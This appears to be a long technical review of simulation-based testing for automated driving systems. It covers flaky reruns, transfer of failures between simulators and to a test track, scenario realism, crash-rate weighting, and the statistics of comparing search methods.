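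Amini and colleagues used the classifiers within the search. If the first classifier predicted that a scenario was stable, the search moved on after one run. Otherwise it repeated the scenario up to ten times in total, and after each new run a second classifier predicted from the spread of the results whether to stop. This took between 3,631 and 4,420 simulations per setup instead of 10,000. The worst values it found lay between those found with one run per scenario and those found with ten. A simpler rule, which always made a second run and continued only if the results differed noticeably, needed 7,391 simulations for Pylot, compared with 3,631 with the classifiers. The difference was much smaller for the other two setups, and for BeamNG.tech the simpler rule needed slightly fewer simulations.

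Amini and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of simulator and driving system, because they did not expect a classifier trained on one combination to work for another. The training data for each came from 1,000 scenarios, each run ten times. At 5.6 minutes per run, one simulator would need about 39 days to produce the Pylot data alone. Training a classifier therefore makes sense only for a tester who plans many more searches with the same simulator and driving system.

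### Borrowing results from nearby scenarios

A search usually runs many similar scenarios, especially once it has settled on a promising region. Klikovits and Arcaini use these as substitutes for reruns. Their method, kNN-averaging, is named after the *k* nearest neighbours of a scenario:

1. The search simulates the new scenario once and stores the result.
2. It finds the most similar scenarios among all those simulated so far. To make speeds and distances comparable, it divides the difference in each parameter by that parameter's standard deviation.
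3. It discards neighbours beyond a maximum distance.
4. It averages the new result with those of the remaining neighbours, giving closer ones more weight, and uses the average as the scenario's fitness.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the search runs the scenario at 22 metres and happens to measure a gap of −1.5 metres. It has already measured gaps of 0.1, 1.9, 0.6 and 2.4 metres for pedestrians at 21.5, 21.8, 22.3 and 22.5 metres. Averaging all five gaps with equal weights gives 0.7 metres, which is much closer to the true mean of 1 metre and requires no extra simulations.

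The method relies on nearby scenarios behaving alike, but they do not at the edge of the tracking fault. Suppose the fault occurs every time between 31 and 34 metres, so a pedestrian at 31.2 metres always gives a gap of −14 metres. If the four neighbours are just below 31 metres and have gaps of almost 10 metres, the average of the five is about 5 metres, and the search would treat a certain collision as a comfortable pass. An oracle that checks the original run would still record the collision, but the average would not direct the search to explore the region further.

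On three standard test problems with artificial noise, averaging brought the reported values closer to the true ones in most settings. Without noise, it made the results worse because it changed values that were already exact. A short maximum distance usually worked better than a long one. The weighting may have contributed, since the published pseudocode can give more distant neighbours negative weights if the maximum distance is greater than 1.

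Klikovits and Arcaini then tried kNN-averaging on Autonomoose, in the scenario where another car ignores a stop sign. Every search had 500 simulations. Running each scenario five times left enough for only ten generations of ten scenarios, while kNN-averaging left enough for 50. They repeated each search ten times and reran the final scenarios 30 times to measure their true quality. A scenario was better if the other car was close and moving slowly.

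The search that did nothing about the noise had the best reported results, but after the reruns it was about as good as most of the others. Averaging over 50 results found better scenarios than running each scenario five times, with either two or four search parameters. This advantage disappeared when the population was doubled to 20 and the number of generations halved, presumably because the scenarios had less time to converge and the neighbours were further away. With a budget of 1,000 simulations, reruns produced the most accurate scores.

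Klikovits and Arcaini's results support the claim that kNN-averaging can make the reported scores more accurate without extra simulations, but there is little evidence that it finds more dangerous scenarios than a search that ignores the noise. Their conclusion that kNN-averaging clearly outperforms the search without it is broader than these results support.

### Reducing a flaky failure to its essentials

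Simulations also need to be repeated when a developer is looking for the cause of a failure, as LEADE does by removing one road user at a time. If the collision occurs in only 24 percent of runs, a single run without an irrelevant car will end without a collision 76 percent of the time, and the car will wrongly seem necessary for the collision. Twelve runs without the car would reduce the chance of this mistake to below 5 percent.

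Delta debugging is a more systematic version of this approach. It removes part of a failing test, checks whether the failure still occurs, and repeats until removing anything more would make the failure disappear. Valle and colleagues adapted it to flaky tests in 2026. Their basic method runs the original test and every shortened version 30 times. It accepts a shortened version if the same kind of failure occurs often enough and looks similar, for instance if a robot leaves its track at about the same place. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened version has to fail in about 12 or more.

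A faster method postpones most of these checks. After each cut, it runs the shortened test once, and if the failure recurs, it makes the next cut immediately. If the test passes, the method runs it 30 times to see whether the failure has become too rare. If it has, the method goes back to an earlier version that still reproduces the failure. The final version must also reproduce the failure often enough in 30 runs.

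Valle and colleagues tested both methods on 14 test cases for a lift controller, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm. The faster method took significantly less time in six cases and was not significantly slower in any. Valle and colleagues suggest that the shortened tests reproduce the failure more reliably because random differences have more time to accumulate in a long test. The acceptance rule probably contributes too, because it rejects versions that fail much less often than the original but accepts any that fail more often.

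Thirty runs per check is only a practical choice. For the lift controller, 10 or 20 runs usually gave equally good shortened tests in less time. For one of the robot's circuits, tests shortened with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure only 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 100 percent for 30 runs. The reduction took 2 hours with 10 runs and 3.3 hours with 30. With 40 runs it took 12 hours and did not improve reproducibility further.

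The approach should also work for cars in traffic, although Valle and colleagues did not test this. A tester could remove road users or start the scenario later. Starting later requires more care, because the driving system may use stored information from earlier in the run. If it had been tracking a pedestrian for three seconds before the collision, a run that begins only one second before may produce a different failure.

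### Rerun everything, or only the failures?

The policy that uses the least compute is to run each scenario once and rerun only those that fail. If 40 of 1,000 scenarios fail, rerunning each of them 20 times adds 800 simulations to the original 1,000, while running every scenario 20 times would take 20,000. Klikovits and Arcaini estimate that running every scenario five times could add 80 to 160 hours to a search with 1,000 evaluations, at one to two minutes per simulation.

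Rerunning only the failures removes false alarms but doesn't find failures that the first run missed. The scenario at 22 metres passes its first run three times out of four, and the tester would then not run it again. If the tester also reruns near misses, by repeating every scenario with a gap below 3 metres, this one will be rerun 92 percent of the time. The tester would still miss the scenario with the occasional tracking fault four times out of five, because it passes with about 12 metres to spare. When the first run misses a failure like that, only rerunning apparently safe scenarios can reveal it.

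In a guided search, it is better to rerun a scenario just before the search relies on it, for instance before it becomes an elite member of the population or the starting point of an inner search. If the reruns wait until the end, the search may already have used most of its simulation budget on variants of a scenario that scored well only by chance.

In the earlier example, one of 100 scenarios is truly more dangerous than the rest. Suppose the search runs all 100 once, reruns the 20 with the smallest gaps five times each, and ranks those 20 by the mean of the new runs. It will put the dangerous scenario first about 63 percent of the time, using 200 simulations. Running every scenario five times raises this to 74 percent but takes 500 simulations.

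The ranking and any estimate of the failure rate should use only the new runs, since the search selected these scenarios because their first runs looked dangerous. If a collision does not recur in four reruns, the best estimate from the new runs is zero out of four. Counting the original run would give one out of five, even if the true rate is 1 percent.

### One failure in five runs

If a scenario fails in 20 of 100 runs, a tester can treat the result as noise or as a finding. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1 and 5 percent of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and that the researchers discarded them. This is understandable for a dataset in which each test needs a single label, but harder to justify in a search for unsafe behaviour. The organisers of the International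 Flaky Test Workshop point out that an unreliable test can still indicate a genuine bug.

Whether to discard a run depends on what differs between the passing and failing runs. Amini and colleagues recommend discarding only runs that violate basic physics, such as one in which the streets disappeared. They would keep runs in which a vehicle suddenly becomes unstable, because these may reveal a real failure.

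In the pedestrian example, the passing and failing runs at 22 metres differ only in whether the car reacts after 0.5 or 0.6 seconds. A real driving system's reaction time can vary too, so the failure is a valid finding that the car's safety margin is too small for this variation. If cars with this system met the same situation 1,000 times with the same variation in reaction time, they would hit about 240 pedestrians. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the timing on a car's own computer may vary more or less than in the simulator.

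A developer also needs more runs to check a repair when the scenario used to fail only some of the time. If it failed in one run out of five, it would pass ten runs in a row 11 percent of the time even if the repair had done nothing. It takes 14 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent. If the scenario used to fail every time, a single pass would show that something had changed.

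## Whether a simulated violation holds elsewhere

A developer who has rerun a collision 100 times knows how often it happens in that simulator, with those versions of the software. More reruns cannot show that it would happen in a different simulator or on a real road. In the pedestrian example, the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and hits a pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead. If the real car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 19.25 metres and misses the pedestrian, even though every rerun in the simulator ends in a collision.

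Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call such a result a false alarm. The opposite error is false confidence, where the simulated car avoids a violation that the real car would commit. If the real car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 23.3 metres to stop and hits a pedestrian 22 metres away, while the simulated car stops in time.

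### Digital siblings

Running the scenario in a second simulator can help identify false alarms. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used this idea in a testing method called digital siblings, described in *Two is Better Than One*. They tested neural networks that steer a car along a generated road with no other traffic. A run fails if the car leaves its lane. The two siblings, BeamNG and a simulator from the education company Udacity, model the car's physics differently.

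1. A separate search in each simulator generates roads on which the car may leave its lane.
2. Each simulator also runs the roads from the other simulator's search.
3. The method groups similar roads by their number of turns and their sharpest bend, and calculates the share of failures in each group for each simulator.
4. It multiplies the two shares to predict how often the car would fail elsewhere.

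The method multiplies the shares of roads in a group that fail in each simulator. If 80 percent fail in one and 50 percent in the other, the prediction is 40 percent. If none fail in one simulator, the prediction is zero. Because the shares are for whole groups, the prediction can indicate agreement where there is none. For example, if two roads in a group of four fail only in BeamNG and the other two fail only in Udacity, the prediction is 25 percent, although no road fails in both.

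Biagiola and colleagues checked the predictions against a third simulator, which models a 1:16-scale electric car. They tested three networks, each trained once on plain simulator images and once on images altered to look real. In four of these six cases, the siblings together predicted failures better than either did alone, though the combination beat the better sibling by only 0.015 to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combination beat the worse sibling in all six cases, which is useful because a tester usually does not know beforehand which simulator is worse.

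These results show that two simulators can help predict what happens in a third. They provide little evidence about driving on real roads, since the reference was a simulation of a toy-sized car. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even physical tests with scaled cars do not by themselves show that results transfer to full-size vehicles.

### Using several simulators within the search

With digital siblings, each search uses only its own simulator, so it can use many of its simulations on failures that the other simulator will not reproduce. MultiSim, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs every road in two simulators during the search. Its genetic algorithm has four objectives: a large deviation from the centre of the lane in each simulator, a small difference between the two deviations, and a large distance from roads it has already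 tried.

The third objective steers the search away from roads on which the simulators disagree, but it also rewards agreement on safe roads. If the car stays exactly in the centre of the lane on a road in both simulators, that road has a difference of zero, and no road with a larger difference can dominate it. A Pareto-based search may therefore keep some roads that don't interest the tester.

The experiments used three lane-keeping systems and three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, the simulator of the small electric car. The researchers reran selected failures from each search five times in every simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for digital siblings and 47 percent for searches in a single simulator.

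The gap between 70 and 47 percent overstates the benefit of the joint search. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in one more, while those from a single simulator had to recur in two more. If each additional simulator independently reproduced 69 percent of failures, two would reproduce 0.69², or about 48 percent. In that case, a tester could search in one simulator, discard the failures that a second does not reproduce, and almost match MultiSim's rate.

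The number of valid failures found in the same time is a fairer comparison, and the results are mixed. For DAVE-2, an older convolutional network, MultiSim's best pair of simulators found about as many valid failures as the best single simulator. For TCP, a newer model that also uses a planned path, BeamNG and Udacity together found significantly more than Udacity or Donkey alone. The best pair also depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, at least 98 percent of the failures were valid for two of the systems, but only about a quarter were valid for TCP.

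Adding a second simulator to a nested search doubles the number of simulations. If the inner search tries 20 variations with 5 reruns each, every scenario needs 200 simulations instead of 100.

Agreement between simulators can also be misleading. Two simulators may share a simplification, such as roads that are always dry and clean, and so produce the same false alarm. If they disagree, perhaps only one models what causes the failure. The imagined tracking fault can occur only if the driving system has to detect the pedestrian from sensor data. A simulator that supplies the pedestrian's true position will not reproduce it, so a tester who keeps only the failures that appear in both simulators will discard a real fault.

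### Predicting when a cheap simulator is enough

SimFusion, the method of Sorokin and colleagues, uses a second, faster simulator to save time. It treats a detailed simulator as the reference and tries to predict when the faster one would give the same verdict.

Before the search, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and labels each one "agree" or "disagree". It trains a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's parameters. During the search, it runs a new scenario in the simulator that needs less compute if this probability is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. A higher threshold would send more scenarios to the detailed simulator and reduce the risk of missing a failure.

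To measure agreement, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, some from random sampling and some from a guided search. For Autoware Mini, the verdict from the simulator that takes less compute matched the verdict from CARLA in 78.5 percent of the scenarios. For FrenetiX, a motion planner that they tested on a motorway with other traffic, the verdicts from CommonRoad and BeamNG.tech matched in 62.3 percent.

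Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios. Error rates published with the results imply that this figure holds for each driving system separately, which gives the following breakdown:

| Verdicts | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| One passes, one fails | 21.5% | 37.7% |

Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7 percent failed in both for Autoware Mini and 4 percent for FrenetiX. The agreement rates are therefore high mostly because so many scenarios were safe.

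These agreement rates are also close to what chance would produce. In the data with 78.5 percent agreement, the error rates imply that one simulator reported failures in about 18 percent of scenarios and the other in about 7 percent. If their results were independent, they would agree about 77.5 percent of the time. In the data with 62.3 percent agreement, the failure rates were about 26 and 15 percent, and independent results would agree about 67 percent of the time, more often than the simulators did.

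It is unclear which simulator reported more of the unconfirmed failures. Sorokin and colleagues write that the less compute-intensive simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but their error rates imply the opposite. They also match the error rates to the two driving systems in the reverse order from the agreement rates. The type of error matters because a false failure wastes a simulation, while a missed one leaves a fault undiscovered.

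The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware Mini scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX. These scores are less impressive than they look, for the same reason as the agreement rates. If agreement is the positive class, a rule that always predicts agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. Better evidence that the classifier helps the search comes from a test in which Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17 percent more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22 percent more for FrenetiX.

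To estimate how many failures SimFusion missed, Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator in the detailed one. In the Autoware Mini scenario with a crossing pedestrian, 20 percent of the sample failed, and for FrenetiX 16 percent did. They do not give the sample size. SimFusion ran about 1,000 pedestrian scenarios in the fast simulator over six searches, so if most of them passed, it missed roughly 200 failures. This may be acceptable when the aim is to collect many failures quickly, and SimFusion did find about twice as many as a search in the detailed simulator alone. But a tester cannot treat a pass in the fast simulator as evidence that the scenario is safe.

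### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

None of these comparisons involves a real car. Researchers who test only in simulation sometimes acknowledge this limit explicitly. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark for unfamiliar situations, does not claim that its results transfer directly to real-world deployment.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simulated failures on a track in California. They scanned the track to build a replica in the SVL simulator and ran Apollo 3.5 in both the simulator and a real car. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, pauses in the road and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts walking, the distance walked before the pause, and the length of the pause. A run counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within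 2.5 metres.

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 scenarios, of which 2 percent were unsafe. They picked seven scenarios to run on a track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

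One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended with the car hitting the dummy. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since picking scenarios at random would probably have produced far fewer unsafe runs. But the transfer rate of 5 in 8 is very uncertain. The eight runs came from only two scenarios, and even if they were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 24 to 91 percent.

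The results for scenarios that were safe in simulation look better, with 14 of 15 runs also safe on the track, but the simulator could still miss many failures. If a tester took 1,000 random scenarios from the same ranges to the track, about 20 would be unsafe in simulation, and at the observed rate 12 or 13 of those would also be unsafe on the track. If 1.3 percent of the other 980 were unsafe on the track too, the simulator would have missed as many unsafe runs as it had correctly predicted. The five runs of clearly safe scenarios cannot rule this out, because five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

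The track runs varied widely. In one scenario, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Part of this variation arose because the dummy's platform could not start automatically, so someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. Apollo also ran on different computers on the track and in the simulator.

To separate these effects from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. They compared the car's trajectories by their largest deviation in space or time, in metres or seconds. The simulated trajectories differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, and from each other by 1 to 4. Variation between repeated simulations was therefore too small to explain the gap between simulator and track. The simulated car turned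 more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed the track data to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between giving way and driving on, and in the fifth it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Two runs of the same scenario failed for different reasons, so a violation that recurs on the track may have a different cause from the one a developer diagnosed in the simulator.

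Track tests are too slow to check every violation from a search. About eight people took half a day to set up this one scenario, and another half day to complete around 25 runs. A tester with 200 violations to check, at four runs each, would need 32 such half days even if no scenario required a new setup. This is a good reason to remove duplicates and flaky scenarios before going to the track.

More recent work has not settled how well failures transfer. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, and cite two in which failures found in simulation transferred only partly to the physical platform. Of the 235 studies, 132 directly compared simulated and real results, but only 61 measured more than one kind of difference, such as sensor data and safety outcomes together. A researcher can make simulated camera images look more real without checking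 whether this changes any test verdict. In 55 studies, the comparison data came from a real road scene with real sensing and real control of the car, though these data include recordings as well as new tests with a physical car.

### How realistic the scenarios are

A violation can recur on a test track and still come from a situation that rarely arises in traffic. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, measures the realism of generated collisions by their similarity to real ones. It compares 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset of scenarios generated for Apollo in the SVL simulator, with 282 collisions in California that involved real cars in autonomous mode.

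| Feature of the collision | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| Dark, with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Vehicles scrape side against side | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 10.1% | 0.4% |

The figures for rain and darkness mainly reflect the search setup in DeepScenario, which split its scenarios about evenly between two kinds of weather and about evenly between two times of day.

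The real figures are also hard to interpret, because they depend on where and when manufacturers tested their cars. San Francisco had precipitation on 18.6 percent of days in 2023, but only 5 percent of the collisions happened in rain. Manufacturers may have tested less when it rained, so this difference does not show that rain makes self-driving cars safer.

Song and colleagues also compared individual collisions by five features: weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision. They encoded each collision as a list of zeros and ones and calculated the distance between the lists. By this measure, the generated collisions were similar to the real ones. However, in one of their tests, a generated collision counts as similar if its nearest real neighbour is closer than the most isolated real collision is to its own nearest neighbour. A single unusual real accident can make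 this test easy to pass. The five features also leave out speed, so hitting a pedestrian at 2 metres per second can count as identical to hitting one at 14.

The purpose of a search for faults is to find dangerous situations before they cause accidents, so it should include some that are missing from accident records. Its mix of situations does not need to match that of past accidents unless someone uses the results to estimate how often the car will crash.

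### Why the share of failures is not a crash rate

Developers would like to estimate crash rates in simulation because measuring them on the road takes so long. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. But the share of failures in a search can't be used as a crash rate, because a search deliberately runs more dangerous scenarios than a car would meet in traffic, and a better search produces a higher share of failures. Fremont and colleagues sampled at random, but their 2 percent is not a crash rate either, because they gave every value in their chosen ranges the same probability, and real pedestrians do not behave in all those ways equally often.

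If the tester knows how often each scenario occurs in traffic and how often the test selected it, importance weights can correct the result. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts with the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

and the sum of these weights, divided by the total number of runs, estimates the failure rate in traffic.

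Suppose the car in the pedestrian example travels at 14 metres per second and a tracking fault occurs in one run out of five. Suppose also that the pedestrian appears less than 21 metres ahead in 0.1 percent of real encounters, and between 31 and 34 metres ahead in 2 percent. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and draws most of them from these two ranges.

| Pedestrian appears at | Share in traffic | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
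|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 21 m | 0.1% | 600 | 600 | 0.00167 | 1 |
| 31 to 34 m | 2% | 200 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Any other distance | 97.9% | 200 | 0 | 4.895 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 640 | – | 5 |

In the test, 64 percent of the runs fail, but the weighted rate is 0.5 percent of encounters. If a car has one such encounter every 10,000 kilometres, this amounts to one collision every 2 million kilometres. Late braking causes 94 percent of the failures in the test, but the tracking fault looks more urgent after weighting because it would cause 80 percent of the collisions in traffic.

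The largest uncertainty comes from the scenarios that the tester considered safe. The 200 passes in the last row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. Since these distances make up almost all real encounters, failures at these distances alone could add nearly 1.5 percentage points to an estimate of 0.5 percent. A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate therefore has to run many simulations of ordinary scenarios, which a search for violations would avoid.

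The method also requires the tester to know *q*(*x*), which must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. A genetic algorithm does not meet these conditions, because each new scenario depends on the results of earlier ones. A tester can still use the algorithm's results to decide which ranges need more runs, and then draw a new random sample with fixed probabilities, as in the table.

Reliable values for *p*(*x*) are also hard to obtain. Accident reports leave out encounters that ended safely, and the share of rainy days in a city is not the same as the share of driving done in rain. The weights correct only for how often scenarios occur. If the simulated car brakes harder than the real one, the weighted rate will be too low even with accurate traffic data.

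### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

A new automated vehicle model must meet the EU's type-approval rules before its maker can sell it there. According to Song and colleagues, these rules require the manufacturer to evaluate the accuracy of any simulator used in testing. Manufacturers must also test reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, as well as those observed in recorded traffic. A search can help find foreseeable scenarios, but the violations it finds are not evidence that the simulator is accurate. To assess accuracy, a manufacturer needs to compare simulated runs with physical tests, as in the matched runs on the track in California.

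## Repeating the whole search to compare methods

To compare search methods, researchers run each one several times, starting from new random scenarios each time. Each repetition covers the whole search, while a rerun repeats only one concrete scenario.

### One search is one data point

For the SimFusion study, Sorokin and colleagues ran each method six times, for three hours each time, on a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the ego vehicle. The search that used only the detailed simulator found 69, 32, 150, 74, 85 and 47 failures, an average of 76. The surrogate-assisted search, which skips simulations whose results it can predict, found 181, 185, 124, 146, 198 and 150, an average of 164. But a researcher who had run each method only once might have seen the third result of each, 150 and 124, and drawn the opposite conclusion.

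Genetic algorithms often differ between runs because a failure found in the first generation can lead to hours of near-copies, but unguided searches vary too. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) gives an example in which three runs of random testing find their first failure after 24, 2 and 274 tests. The average is 100, which is far from all three results.

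In a comparison of methods, each search counts as one data point, even though it runs hundreds of simulations, because the tests within a search depend on each other. The search with 32 failures ran 320 tests and the one with 150 failures ran 380, both using the same method. If the tests were independent, these failure rates of 10 and 39 percent would be about nine standard errors apart, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of a difference between methods.

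Repeating the whole search with each method lets us estimate how much the result of a new search would vary, and how likely that search is to beat one that uses another method. These estimates apply to the driving system, simulator, scenario space and budget in the experiment, and may not hold for others.

### Comparing ranks

Suppose a guided search finds 9, 12 and 14 violations in three repetitions, and random sampling finds 6, 8 and 10. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann-Whitney U-test, uses only the order of these numbers. The order from lowest to highest is 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14, so the guided search's results have ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14.

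If the two methods were equally good, any three of the six ranks would be equally likely to belong to the guided search. There are 20 ways to choose three ranks, and two of them add up to at least 14 (3 + 5 + 6 and 4 + 5 + 6). Two more are just as extreme in the other direction. The two-sided *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large between two equally good methods, is therefore 4/20, or 0.2. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05.

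The Vargha-Delaney effect size, written *Â*₁₂, estimates the probability that a search with the first method beats a search with the second. The example has nine pairs of searches, and the guided search wins eight of them, so *Â*₁₂ is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a win. The same number follows from the rank sum *R*₁ of the first method:

*Â*₁₂ = (*R*₁/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2)/*n*,

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of repetitions of the two methods. Here this is (14/3 − 2)/3 = 0.89. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to win, and by a common convention an effect of 0.71 or more counts as large.

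Arcuri and Briand recommend reporting an effect size because a *p*-value also depends on the number of repetitions. Enough repetitions make even a trivial difference significant, and with very few, no difference can be significant. The table shows the lowest two-sided *p*-value each test can give, which occurs when one method wins every comparison. The signed-rank test is a related test for paired results.

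| Repetitions per method | Rank-sum test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

### LEADE's five runs

Tian and colleagues repeated their comparison five times for LEADE, the two-layer search that starts from traffic videos. They report only the lowest, highest and average results, but these are enough to run the rank-sum test.

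| Method | Scenarios with a violation | Videos that led to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| LEADE | 105 to 176 | 66 to 81 |
| LEADE_r (random variant) | 59 to 101 | 48 to 62 |
| M-CPS | 21 to 55 | 18 to 31 |

LEADE's worst run found 105 violating scenarios and the random variant's best run found 101. LEADE's five runs therefore have ranks 6 to 10, which add up to 40. Of the 252 ways to choose five ranks out of ten, only this one adds up to 40, and only ranks 1 to 5 are as extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The effect size is (40/5 − 3)/5 = 1. The number of videos gives the same *p*-value and effect size, because LEADE's lowest count (66) is again higher than the random variant's highest (62).

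The figures for LEADE come from the paper's table, which gives an average of 143. The paper's text gives an average of 167 and a range of 155 to 176, which cannot describe the same five runs. The test result is the same either way, since LEADE's lowest count is above 101 in both the table (105) and the text (155), but the size of the lead is less certain. LEADE found 1.8 times as many violating scenarios as the random variant according to the table, and 2.1 times as many according to the text.

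Tian and colleagues call the variation between runs slight. That fits the range in the text, but in the table the best run found 68 percent more violating scenarios than the worst. The gap between the methods in the table is also narrow. If LEADE's worst run had found 100 violating scenarios instead of 105, it might have fallen below one of the random variant's runs. The *p*-value would then have been 0.016, which is still significant.

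LEADE's lead is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky random start. It could still come from extra simulations in the inner layer, which would have helped LEADE in all five runs. If all five runs used the same 100 videos, they also don't show how much the result depends on the choice of videos.

### SimFusion's six runs

SimFusion chooses between a fast and a detailed simulator for each scenario. Sorokin and colleagues list the failures confirmed in the detailed simulator for each search, so anyone can recalculate the statistics. The table compares SimFusion with whichever other method had the highest average in each scenario.

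| Scenario | Method | Failures in each search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | SimFusion | 289, 257, 254, 166, 234, 281 | 246.8 |
| | Surrogate-assisted | 181, 185, 124, 146, 198, 150 | 164.0 |
| Cut-in | SimFusion | 197, 148, 181, 215, 181, 142 | 177.3 |
| | Detailed simulator only | 135, 120, 182, 165, 59, 111 | 128.7 |
| FrenetiX on a motorway | SimFusion | 37, 47, 45, 39, 48, 47 | 43.8 |
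| | Surrogate-assisted | 16, 22, 28, 47, 50, 56 | 36.5 |

For emergency braking, SimFusion has ranks 4 and 8 to 12, which add up to 54. The effect size is (54/6 − 3.5)/6, or 0.92. There are 924 ways to choose six ranks out of twelve, and seven of them give a sum of at least 54, so the two-sided *p*-value is 14/924. The same calculation for the other scenarios gives these results:

| Scenario | Pairs won by SimFusion | Effect size | Two-sided *p* |
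|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 33 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.015 |
| Cut-in | 30 of 36 | 0.83 | 0.065 |
| FrenetiX on a motorway | 20 of 36 | 0.56 | about 0.8 |

For FrenetiX, the 20 pairs consist of 19 wins and two ties.

Sorokin and colleagues mark all three leads as statistically significant, with a large effect size. Their counts support this only for emergency braking. A one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that SimFusion is better, would lower the *p*-value for the cut-in scenario to 0.032, but no version of the rank-sum test makes the difference for FrenetiX significant. Comparing the share of tests that failed, instead of the number of failures, makes the leads for the cut-in scenario and FrenetiX significant, but the lead for emergency braking is then no longer significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.6. The full test results are in a separate replication package and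 may come from a different calculation.

The evidence that SimFusion beats the weaker baselines is much stronger. In all six remaining comparisons, SimFusion's worst search found more failures than the baseline's best, which gives a *p*-value of 0.002. SimFusion is clearly better than using the detailed simulator alone for emergency braking and FrenetiX, and probably better for the cut-in scenario. The headline figure of 2.1 times as many failures comes from averaging the counts across scenarios. The ratio was 3.2 for emergency braking, 1.4 for the cut-in and 2.7 for FrenetiX.

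The FrenetiX results also show how averages and ranks can differ. SimFusion's average is 20 percent higher, but it wins only slightly more than half of the pairs. The surrogate-assisted search had three poor runs and three good ones, two of them better than any of SimFusion's. A tester with time for only one search might still prefer SimFusion, because its worst run found 37 failures, compared with 16 for the surrogate-assisted search.

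### How many repetitions are enough

Arcuri and Briand reviewed papers from 2009 in two leading software engineering venues and a specialised symposium on search. Of the 16 that used randomised algorithms, about half relied on a single run, and only six had an experiment with at least 30 runs. None reported a standardised effect size. The journal version, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, extended the review to 2010 and reached a similar conclusion.

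Many researchers treat 30 repetitions as a rule of thumb. Arcuri and Briand trace the number to behavioural science and know of no evidence that it suits randomised algorithms. They recommend as many runs as possible, and thousands where each run is quick. They make an exception for system tests in which every test is slow, and this exception covers driving simulations.

Recent studies of driving systems use far fewer. Liang and colleagues repeated their experiments with PtoP four times, Tian and colleagues used five repetitions and Sorokin and colleagues six. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the difference. If the true effect size is *A*, a standard approximation for the number of repetitions per method is

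1.3/(*A* − 0.5)².

For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, an effect of 0.83, as in the cut-in scenario, requires about 12 repetitions. An effect of 0.71 requires about 30, and one of 0.56 requires more than 350. Six repetitions can therefore reveal a very large difference, but a non-significant result from so few is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

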